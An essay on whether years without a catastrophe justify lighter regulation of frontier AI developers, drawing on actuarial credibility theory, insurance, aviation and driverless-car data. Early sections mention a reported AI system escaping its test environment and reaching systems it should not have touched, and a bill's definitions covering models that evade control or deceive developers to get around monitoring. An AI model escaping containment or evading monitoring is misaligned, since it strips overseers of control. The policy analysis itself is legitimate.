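# Can a clean safety record justify regulatory relief for frontier AI developers?

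## The argument for relief and its premises

Regulators and insurers often go easier on people and firms with good records. A motorist who makes no claims pays less for insurance. The UK government (2013) planned a version of this for farm inspections, called "earned recognition", in which officials would consider a farm's record of meeting standards and send inspectors where they expected more breaches.

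California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make companies building the most capable AI models publish safety plans, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). These duties take time and money, and a company that has gone some years without causing a disaster can argue that it has earned lighter regulation. But the disasters these laws target are very large and rare, so a dangerous company and a safe one can both go years without one.

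### Terms, with one bill as the example

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers mostly identify these companies by computing power and money, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses both. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

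Under the bill, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Duties increase with each tier, up to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

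A catastrophic loss is harm on the scale that such laws exist to prevent. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

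- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than another such model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The thresholds are typical for the United States, where CSIS found that current bills set them at 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion.

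A clean record is a period in which nobody recorded a qualifying loss or incident for a developer. The bill counts a loss as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, so a developer whose model assisted ten thousand separate frauds, costing several billion dollars in total, could still have no catastrophic loss on its record. A developer with no catastrophic losses can also have a poor record in the bill's wider category, the "critical safety incident". This category covers harm from a catastrophe, theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring.

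That gap was already visible when the bill appeared. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it should not have touched. A month later, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

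Regulatory relief means a lighter duty for one developer. It can take several forms:

- Fewer audits, or audits that cover less.
- Higher thresholds, so that a duty starts at a larger model or a larger budget. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds (never lower them), but for every developer at once. Relief based on a record would raise them for one company.
- Faster review before a model's release. Time in review became expensive in June 2026, when, according to the advocacy group ARI in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.
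- Lower premiums, if a law makes developers carry insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how far insurers could take on a regulator's role at the frontier.
- Protection from liability, so that victims of a catastrophe could not sue or would have to prove more.

Protection from liability is the most contested of these. Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Munis (2026) described in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, a frontier developer that published a safety plan would not be liable for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for over $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the plan was a very weak requirement for near-total protection. The protection did not depend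 on a developer's record, though a different version could. By June OpenAI had written, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that liability rules should not give "blanket safe harbors". ARI goes further and wants compliance with federal rules to create no immunity and no presumption against liability.

### Why people want relief

The plainest reason for relief is cost. Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape", which the bill does by exempting them based on size. Relief for a clean record would do the same for companies too big for that exemption. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice raised a concern beyond money, objecting that the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft could expose trade secrets, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation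 bill* reported.

Inspectors are also scarce. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would evaluate the most capable models before release, but developers could deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observed in its commentary on the blueprint that most of what the system needs to work does not exist yet. Inspecting safe developers leaves less time for inspecting risky ones. The UK government gave this reason for its Regulators' Code, which aims to let regulators concentrate on businesses that break the rules.

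This is a decent argument, but it supports moving inspections rather than reducing them. The British farm plan stated explicitly that total visits need not fall. Moving inspections also works better with thousands of farms than with what Franklin called a "handful" of AI companies, because a regulator has few other places to send an inspector and any of the companies might cause a catastrophe.

Another argument for relief is fairness. A company that has spent heavily on safety can reasonably resent carrying the same regulatory burden as one that has not. Supporters also hope that relief will motivate companies to be careful, since they could lose it.

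### The four premises

None of these reasons shows that a clean record is the right thing to base relief on. For that, an advocate needs something like the following:

1. The record shows what happened. If a qualifying loss or incident had occurred, it would be in the record.
2. What happened reveals the underlying risk. A developer with a clean record is probably safer than one without.
3. That risk carries over to the developer's next models.
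4. The relief is worth more than the harm it may allow.

A developer that has gone three years without a catastrophic loss can be compared with a motorist who has gone ten years without a claim. The motorist's insurance discount is about as well founded as a reward for a clean record can be.

The argument's first premise is that the safety record is accurate. Car insurers usually hear about serious collisions because another driver wants compensation. An AI catastrophe that killed 50 people would also be noticed, but people might not connect the deaths with a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that without changes to liability law, courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for some harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because causation would be too hard to establish. Lesser incidents are more of a problem because the developer may be the only party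 that knows about them, as when a model escapes its test environment but does no damage outside. The premise therefore looks fairly strong for catastrophes and much weaker for lesser incidents.

The motorist's case is strongest in the step from outcomes to risk. Insurers have records on huge numbers of drivers and can check whether those with clean records go on to claim less. Workers' compensation insurers in the United States similarly base each employer's premium partly on its own past losses, a practice called experience rating. Gillam's *Workers Compensation Experience Rating* describes tests that sorted employers by their past losses and then tracked their losses in the next period. Premiums adjusted for past losses matched the later losses much better than unadjusted premiums did. Gillam also cautions that any single accident is probably pure chance.

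The details of these insurers' method weaken the developer's argument. *ABCs of Experience Rating*, published by the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which runs the scheme in most states, compares an employer with one $50,000 loss to a similar employer with ten $5,000 losses. The second employer gets the worse rating because frequent small accidents predict future costs better than one big one. Very large losses are so rare that counting them in full makes the predictions worse, so the scheme caps them. In NCCI's example, a $500,000 loss counts as $250,000. The scheme also limits the discount for small employers with no losses, because such an employer can go for years without a claim and then have one injury that costs many times its total premium.

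A developer's record of catastrophes consists entirely of the kind of event that NCCI trims because it predicts badly. It may also fail to separate anyone from anyone. If no developer has yet caused a catastrophic loss, then the careful and the careless have the same record, and a rule that gives relief for a clean one gives it to all of them. (How far to trust one party's own record over the average for its class is what actuaries call credibility.)

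The argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past. The motorist will probably drive the same car on the same roads next year. Employers change more, so NCCI rates them on about three years of data and drops the oldest year each time, which lets new safety programs and technology affect the rating. A developer can change the source of the risk in a single release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the White House to consider government review before release, for the first time under the current administration. Anthropic's record up to that month came from earlier models. Some of what produced that record, such as the staff, security practices and testing habits, would carry over to Mythos, but the hazard had changed.

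Finally, the benefits of relief have to outweigh the risk of misjudging the developer. If a regulator makes that mistake, the loss falls largely on third parties and may be impossible to correct, whereas an insurer that misjudges the motorist has undercharged on one policy among many and can correct the premium next year.

The only harm that counts against relaxing a duty is the harm that duty would have prevented. If an audit never catches anything, regulators can drop it without causing harm, but they should then drop it for every developer, regardless of safety record. For duties that do prevent harm, whether a clean record justifies relief depends on the duty. Skipping a routine paperwork audit risks less than skipping a test of whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, so a record too thin to justify skipping the test might still justify skipping the audit.

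### Evidence and reward

People give two justifications for relief and often fail to distinguish them. The first is that a clean record is evidence that a developer is probably low-risk and so needs less watching. The second is that relief rewards a clean record, so developers that expect the reward will take more care. NCCI lists both as the main benefits of experience rating. For Gillam, the primary goal is a rate that is correct for each employer's potential for loss, and the incentive for safety is a welcome side effect. On this view, the rating concerns only future losses. It does not pay employers back for past savings, and a surcharge is not a punishment. Gillam therefore objects to project owners who refuse bids from contractors with surcharges and to regulators who attach penalty programs to surcharges.

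The two justifications rest on different premises. A clean record is equally good evidence of low risk whether or not the developer knew about the scheme. A reward can work even if the record proves very little, but it only works if developers know about the relief in advance, want it, and can affect the outcome by being careful. The actuary Paul Dorweiler, in a 1934 passage quoted by Gillam, made a similar point about workers' compensation, which he thought suited experience rating because employers can fix dangerous conditions and enforce safe practices.

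In car insurance, economists have found ways to test whether a discount for a clean record changes drivers' behavior or only sorts good risks from bad. Drivers with more past claims tend to have more future ones because some people are worse drivers. But if a claim also makes the next one more expensive, and drivers respond to that, each driver should claim less often after a claim than before it. Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance*, show how data that follow drivers over time can separate these effects. Abbring and Chiappori (2004), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, looked for the response in French car insurance and found no evidence of it. *Better Safe than Sorry?*, a study of Dutch drivers, did find that drivers responded to the incentive, so the answer may vary between schemes. The Dutch study also looked at whether drivers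 choose to file a claim at all. AI developers face a similar choice, because rewarding a clean record gives them a reason to keep incidents out of it, which makes the record worse evidence.

The two justifications also call for different rules. Suppose a developer with three clean years replaces its model with a far more capable one. If relief rests on evidence, it should shrink or lapse, because the old record is weak evidence about the new model. If relief is a reward, the developer has already earned it, and withdrawing it at every major release would give a company that releases several models a year little reason to work for it.

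## How much weight one developer's record deserves

A regulator who treats a clean record as evidence still has to decide how strong the evidence is. Actuaries make the same decision whenever they price insurance for a firm or a driver with a few years of history, and they call their methods for it credibility theory. In 1918 Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, used a machine shop as an example. An insurer that knows nothing else about the shop should charge it the average rate for machine shops. But the shop also has its own accident history, which usually disagrees with the average, and the insurer has to give each its proper weight. The modern form is a weighted average:

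estimated risk = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Z is the credibility of the record, a number from 0 to 1. If a shop had half as many accidents as the average shop and Z is 0.2, its estimated risk is 10% below the average. For a party with no losses, the first term is zero, so a clean record lowers the estimate by the fraction Z. A developer with a clean record and a Z of 0.05 has an estimated risk 5% below its class average.

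In Whitney's analysis, a record deserves more weight when the insured party has more exposure and when true risk varies more within its class, and less when the insurer knows the class average well. Whitney also left fire insurance out of the scheme. Fires are so rare that one property's record is weak evidence, and the insurer has to rate the property by its class. A developer's record of catastrophes looks much more like a property's fire record than a machine shop's accident record.

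### The full-credibility standard

The older way to set Z is limited-fluctuation credibility, in which an actuary calculates how much data would justify ignoring the class average altogether. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives this amount. The actuary first picks a tolerance, for example that the observed number of claims should fall within 5% of the expected number 95% of the time. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With N expected claims, the standard deviation is a fraction 1/√N of the expected number, and 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of it. Setting 1.96/√N equal to 0.05 gives N = (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,537 expected claims.

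A developer that causes a catastrophe once in a hundred years on average would need about 154,000 years to reach the full-credibility standard of 1,537 expected catastrophes. Below that standard, the actuary sets Z, the weight given to the developer's own record, to the square root of the fraction achieved. Five years of operation at a 1% annual risk amount to 0.05 expected catastrophes, so Z is about 0.006. Actuaries usually count actual claims instead, because they don't know the expected number, and a clean record then gets a Z of exactly zero. These calculations cover only how often losses happen. Estimating the cost of losses takes more data, and no amount is enough if the variance of loss sizes is infinite.

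This standard is too strict to settle the question, though, because a record far too limited to rely on alone can still improve a prediction based on the class average. Canadian motorists in the late 1950s made about 0.087 claims per car per year, so a single motorist would have needed over 17,000 years of driving to reach full credibility. Yet insurers gave motorists discounts after one year, and later claims showed that the discounts were justified.

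### Luck and real differences

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann gave his name to a formula that measures this improvement:

Z = n / (n + K), where K = variance within a risk / variance between risks

Here n is the number of years of data. The variance within a risk is how much one party's yearly losses vary by chance, averaged over the class. The variance between risks is how much the parties' true long-run averages differ. If K is 4, four years of data give a Z of one half. Among estimates that are linear in the party's average loss, this one has the smallest expected squared error.

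If every member of a class were equally dangerous, the variance between risks would be zero, and so would the credibility weight Z. A clean record would then be pure luck, however long it ran. So we can't tell how much weight a record deserves by looking only at the party that holds it. Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, found this remarkable because experience rating is meant to judge each party individually.

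The gamma-Poisson model makes the formula concrete. Each party has its own true rate of losses per year, and its actual losses follow a Poisson distribution with that rate. Across the class, the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/β and the variance between parties is α/β². After a party has had c losses in n years, the best estimate of its rate is

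(α + c) / (β + n)

The insurer in effect starts with β years of imaginary experience containing α losses, then adds the party's real years and losses. K equals β in this model because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so K is α/β divided by α/β². After n years with no losses, the estimate falls from α/β to α/(β + n), a proportional cut of n/(β + n).

### What a clean year is worth for a motorist

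Car insurance actuaries can check how much weight, or credibility, a driver's past record deserves by looking at the driver's later claims. In *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience* (1959), Bailey and Simon used records for policy years 1957 and 1958 from nearly every insurer in Canada outside Saskatchewan. Insurers there sorted private cars into four groups: A for three or more years without an accident, X for two years, Y for one year, and B for everyone else. The largest class of cars, those driven for pleasure with no male driver under 25, supplied 3.3 million car-years and 288,000 claims.

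Bailey and Simon compared each group's claim frequency with the average for its class. They counted claims per $1,000 of premium, with all premiums restated at the same rates. Places with many accidents have both higher premiums and more drivers in the worse groups, so counting claims per car would have confused the effect of the driver with the effect of the place. In the largest class, drivers with three clean years had 0.920 times the average frequency. A clean record lowers a driver's estimated frequency by a fraction equal to the record's credibility, so three clean years had a credibility of 1 − 0.920 = 0.080. The same calculation gave 0.046 for drivers with at least one clean year and 0.068 for those with at least two.

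They also checked the one-year figure using group B, which had 1.476 times the average frequency. They estimated that its members had averaged 1.044 accidents in the year before, about twelve times the class average. Solving the weighted-average formula for Z gives 0.043, close to the earlier 0.046. So a clean year lowered a driver's expected claims by less than 5%, while being in group B was associated with a 48% increase.

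These credibilities look far too small to explain the discounts. Wittick's *The Canadian Merit Rating Plan for Individual Automobile Risks* lists discounts of 10% for group Y, 20% for X and 35% for A, although a group A driver's record justified an estimate only 8% lower.

The two percentages are measured against different baselines. Canadian insurers took the 35% off the rate for group B, which was mostly drivers with a claim or conviction in the past year, plus some newly licensed drivers. Wittick reports 14.0 liability claims per hundred cars in group B for 1957, against 7.8 in group A and 8.6 for the class as a whole. Group A's claim rate was far below group B's but only a little below the average, because group A made up 83% of the class. If insurers applied the listed discounts to the cars in Bailey and Simon's tables, a group A driver paid about 7% less than the average premium, which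 is close to the 8% that the record justified.

A developer that cites the motorist's 35% is therefore citing a discount from the rate for people who have just had an accident. The equivalent rate for AI would be whatever a regulator demands of a company that has recently caused a catastrophe. If no company has caused one, every developer is in group A, so group A's average is the class average and a clean record justifies no discount from it.

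Hazam, in *Discussions of Papers Read at the November 1959 Meeting*, doubted that the Canadian results could support the discounts that many American insurers were then offering. He calculated that if one clean year has a credibility of 0.046, two should have 0.088 and three 0.126, but the Canadian figures were only 0.068 and 0.080. Bailey and Simon (1960), in *Two Studies in Automobile Insurance Ratemaking*, attributed some of this shortfall to new drivers entering the class. They concluded that a driver's own chance of an accident also changes considerably from year to year, which makes old clean years weaker evidence of present risk, and they suspected that changes in annual mileage were the reason. A developer's risk probably changes even faster, in which case formulas that assume a constant rate give its record too much weight.

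Even a discount that is right on average can go to most of the dangerous drivers. In *Discussions of Papers*, a reply to the 1960 studies, the Montreal insurance manager Martin described an imaginary population in which most drivers have 5 accidents per hundred drivers a year and a small group has 20. This population closely reproduced the Canadian figures, but sorting drivers by class and record still fell well short of identifying the bad ones. A driver in the high-risk group has a 55% chance of going three years without an accident, so more than half of that group would get the best discount.

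### The same sum for an AI developer

Nobody knows how often a frontier developer will cause a catastrophic loss, so any numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the average developer causes one every hundred years, a rate of 1% a year, and that α is 1, which makes β 100. An α of 1 already assumes that developers differ a good deal, because it makes the standard deviation of their true rates as large as the average rate. Relative to the average, that spread is wider than among the Canadian motorists, whose one-year credibility implies an α of about 1.8.

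Five clean years lower the estimate by less than a twentieth, to 1/105, or about 0.95% a year. Halving the original estimate would take a hundred clean years.

The formula can also be written as Z = E/(E + α), where E is the number of losses expected for an average member of the class over the same period. A motorist has about 0.26 expected claims in three years of driving. A developer has 0.05 expected catastrophes in five years at a 1% annual risk, about the same as a motorist's expected claims over seven months. A developer picked at random from the class would have a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for those five years, so a clean record over that period does little to distinguish one developer from the rest.

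Measuring a developer's record in requests instead of years does not by itself change E. If there are a billion times as many requests as years, the chance of a catastrophe per request is a billion times smaller. A developer might still argue for using requests, since its models answer billions of them and almost any could have gone wrong. Actuaries do allow for this kind of change. The version that Open Actuarial Textbooks gives for fleets of vehicles uses the number of vehicle-years in place of the number of years.

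The switch does help a developer with more use than its rivals, if risk grows in proportion to use. With ten times the average use, the expected number of catastrophes over five years is 0.5, and Z rises to a third. But ten times the use also means ten times the risk, so the developer's estimate starts at 10% a year, and five clean years lower it only to 6.7%. On these assumptions, the largest companies have the most informative records, but misjudging their risk is also the most dangerous.

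### If developers differ enormously

The strongest argument for relief is that α = 1 understates how much developers differ. One company might guard its model weights well and test every release for months while another does neither, and their chances of a catastrophe could differ a thousandfold. If the average stays at 1% but α is 0.1, then β is 10, and five clean years lower the estimate by 5/15, or a third.

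| | α = 1, β = 100 | α = 0.1, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate before any record | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Rate of the median developer | 0.7% a year | 0.006% a year |
| Share of developers below the average | 63% | 83% |
| Estimate after five clean years | 0.95% a year | 0.67% a year |
| Estimate after one catastrophe in five years | 1.9% a year | 7.3% a year |

With α at 0.1, most developers are almost perfectly safe. The median developer would cause a catastrophe about once in 17,000 years. The riskiest sixth or so have above-average rates and account for 93% of all expected catastrophes. Clean years count for more in such a class because the worst developers tend to have a catastrophe within a few years. A developer with a rate of 20% a year has only a 37% chance of lasting five years without one, while a safe developer is almost certain to.

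This is a serious argument, and cutting the estimated risk by a third is substantial. If the law required insurance, and insurers charged in proportion to expected losses, the lower risk would justify a third off that part of the premium. It is a weaker reason for relief from audits or tests. A safety test that is well worth its cost when the risk is 1% a year is usually still worth it at 0.67%, since only a requirement that was barely worthwhile at 1% would stop being worthwhile.

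Anyone who argues that developers differ enough for a clean record to earn real relief must also accept that a single catastrophe would justify much heavier regulation. If the differences are that large, five clean years lower the estimate by only a third, while one catastrophe in five years multiplies it by seven (bottom row of the table).

### What could show that developers differ

It would take a long time for losses to show how much risk differs between developers. The standard estimate of the variance between risks takes the variance of the parties' average losses and subtracts the part that luck would produce. If no developer has had a catastrophe, both parts are zero, and K is zero divided by zero. If one developer then has a catastrophe, the two parts are equal and the estimated variance is still zero, no matter how many developers are observed or for how many years. If two developers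 have one each, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Open Actuarial Textbooks warns that the method cannot be used when this happens. The estimate can turn positive only after some developer has caused catastrophes in two different years, and by then regulators would already know which company to inspect.

Researchers have found this problem with airlines, which have far more exposure than AI developers and a good public record of every fatal crash. *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings* (Barnett, Abraham and Schimmel, 1979) compared the 18 main U.S. domestic airlines and found that their records differed less than would be expected by chance alone. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a study for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, later presented rankings of eight major carriers by passengers' risk of death in each of three overlapping decades.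 A different airline ranked safest in each period, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two. The study concluded that past accident records did not help travelers choose a safer airline from such a group.

The airlines may still have differed in safety. *Airlines as Baseball Players* (Czerwinski and Barnett, 2006) points out that fatal crashes are so rare that even a very uneven split of them is unlikely to be statistically significant. An advocate of relief can likewise argue that a lack of evidence for large differences between AI developers is only weak evidence that there are none. That is fair, but α = 0.1 is then an assumption that the record can't support.

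Safety did differ between groups of airlines. After the United States deregulated air travel, new jet carriers entered the market. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, found that most of them had perfect safety records, with no fatal crashes. As a group, however, the new carriers had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established airlines in 1979–86. Whether a carrier was new was therefore a better guide to its risk than whether it had ever had a fatal crash. A regulator who gave relief for clean records would have given it to most of the new carriers, despite the group's higher risk.

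Without loss data, an actuary can fall back on judgment. Bühlmann argued that insurers had always relied on subjective judgments and made better decisions when they stated those judgments openly. A regulator could likewise look at how developers guard their weights, test their models and respond to warnings, and conclude that some are far safer than others.

But a regulator who can see those differences can act on them directly, by giving relief for good security or thorough testing. It can also group developers with similar practices into classes. Members of each class then differ less, so a clean record deserves less weight. Bailey and Simon saw this among insured drivers in Canada. The ratio of the credibility of three clean years to expected annual claims was between 0.54 and 0.61 in the four classes that insurers had defined more narrowly, compared with 0.92 in the broad pleasure-driving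 class. They concluded that individual records would add little to a highly refined classification system.

The Canadian system was much less refined. Bailey and Simon found almost as much variation within the largest class as among all drivers, so a driver's record kept most of its value after insurers accounted for age, sex and use. AI regulators may be in the same position if much of what makes a developer dangerous is invisible from outside. A clean record would then provide information that inspections miss. The value of that information depends on how much developers differ in these hidden ways, which nobody has measured.

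### A class with a handful of members

The formula gives most of the weight to the class average, which for the motorists was based on 288,000 claims. There are few frontier developers, and if none has had a catastrophe, their average is zero. Taken literally, the formula would then combine two zeros and estimate zero risk for every developer.

A class average may also describe few of the class's members. Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, calculated a worldwide death risk of one in 3.0 million per scheduled flight for 2000–2007 and observed that few if any countries were at that level. The same would be true of a class of developers with α at 0.1. Its average risk would be 1% a year, but most members would be almost harmless and a few would be far riskier than 1%.

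Insurers who have no loss history for a risk sometimes rely on experience with a similar one. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) includes a speaker's account of how Lloyd's of London, the first company to insure a car, treated the car as a ship that navigated on land. In 1955 Laurence Longley-Cook, chief actuary of the insurer INA, had to judge the risk of two airliners colliding in midair, which had never happened. The American Academy of Actuaries recounts that he used data on airline accidents in general and estimated that zero to four collisions might happen over the next ten years. He advised that the risk was too large to ignore in pricing and that reinsurance seemed essential. A collision happened two years later and another four years after that.

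Longley-Cook had a record with no collisions across the whole airline industry, and he used it to recommend more protection. He could do this because other kinds of airline accident were common enough to count and plausibly related to collisions. For AI, the answer would depend largely on the comparison chosen. Software failures, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks would each give a different class average, and a developer and its regulator would probably pick different ones.

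A developer could argue that if the 1% is a guess, it should not outweigh the developer's actual five-year record. It could cite Whitney's analysis, under which a party's own record deserves more weight the less an insurer knows about the class average.

But developers share this uncertainty. If 1% is too high, it is too high for all of them, so the evidence is their combined clean years. Suppose six developers have the same unknown rate, the regulator's best guess is 1% with α = 1, and each has had five clean years. The thirty years together lower the estimate to 1/130, or about 0.77%. That is a cut of nearly a quarter, compared with about a twentieth from one developer's own five years. The lower estimate applies equally to all six, and to a seventh that started training its first frontier model last week. It would justify lighter duties for the whole class, such as the across-the-board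 rise in thresholds that the FRONTIER Act allows.

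## What years without a catastrophe can prove

All developers' combined years without a catastrophe could justify lighter duties for the whole class, depending on how low a risk that many years can establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophic loss, which makes 20 developer-years. If each causes catastrophes at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−λn). Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the rate of ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

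For 20 developer-years, the bound is 3/20, or 15% a year for each developer. Five developers at that rate would cause an average of 0.75 catastrophes a year, with a better than even chance of at least one in any given year. Showing that the rate for each developer is below 1 in 10,000 a year would require about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or about 6,000 years for five developers.

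The 15% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and nothing in the record suggests that the true rate is near it. But the record is also weak evidence for choosing between much lower rates. The chance of 20 developer-years without a catastrophe is 82% if the rate is 1% a year, and 99.8% if it is 0.01%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 55%.

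The calculation assumes that every developer-year is an independent trial at the same constant rate. If developers have different rates, the 15% applies only to their average. For a developer that wants relief based on its own four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year.

Independence between developers is also doubtful. They train their models in similar ways and face the same attackers. If the danger in a given year depends mostly on whether someone has found a way around safeguards that all five use, then observing five developers for one year is closer to running one trial than five.

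*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a longer run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence that software meets its target, if the assessor allows for correlation between tests. A very long run may only mean that the tests resemble each other. This problem disappears if the software might contain no faults at all. The paper's example is a nuclear protection system so simple that an assessor is 70% confident it is fault-free, a level of confidence nobody could have in a frontier model.

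### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Civil aviation requires airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a critical system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, proving through testing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

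Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a clean test of t₀ hours:

1. Before the test, the observer treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible.
2. A program with rate λ gets through the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so the observer now gives each rate a weight proportional to that. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are t₀e^(−λt₀).
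3. The chance of a further t clean hours is e^(−λt) for a known rate. Averaged over the weights, it is t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand. An observer would have to see a billion clean hours before giving even odds on a billion more. By the same formula, a developer with four clean years has an even chance of four more and a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next year.

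Hardly anyone is that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini call this starting point "rather unrealistic". They therefore also considered an observer with prior beliefs, which they described with the gamma distribution that actuaries use for accident rates. In one of their examples, the observer concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by 4.2 percentage points.

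A developer might instead argue that its safety process has worked on every model so far. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument too. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Even this is generous, because "success" here means that the product really was ultra-reliable, and a model that has not yet caused a catastrophe may only have been lucky.

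A developer also can't get a tiny probability by multiplying together the failure rates of several layers of protection unless those layers fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Likewise, a request that gets past a model's own training may also tend to get past the filter behind it.

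Very reliable software exists. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew how reliable the switches were only because many copies had been running for years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not help, because there is too little evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by testing.

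Regulators added duties because they could not rely on operating experience to prove safety. Aviation authorities stopped asking for a numerical failure probability for software and instead required good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs separate protection for when the software fails. A frontier developer that asks to drop duties because of its operating experience is asking regulators to do the opposite.

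### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a better test of what a safety record can prove, because they build up exposure much faster than AI developers do. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles.

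| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars were safe enough to release.

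Ten years later, such distances look more achievable. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had a little over 1,000, or 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

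In September 2026 Waymo called these data "unequivocal". That seems fair for injuries on ordinary streets in the five metropolitan areas covered. The company ran the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and outside researchers have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, compared 50 million driverless miles with human driving and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Its figures for all crashes ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

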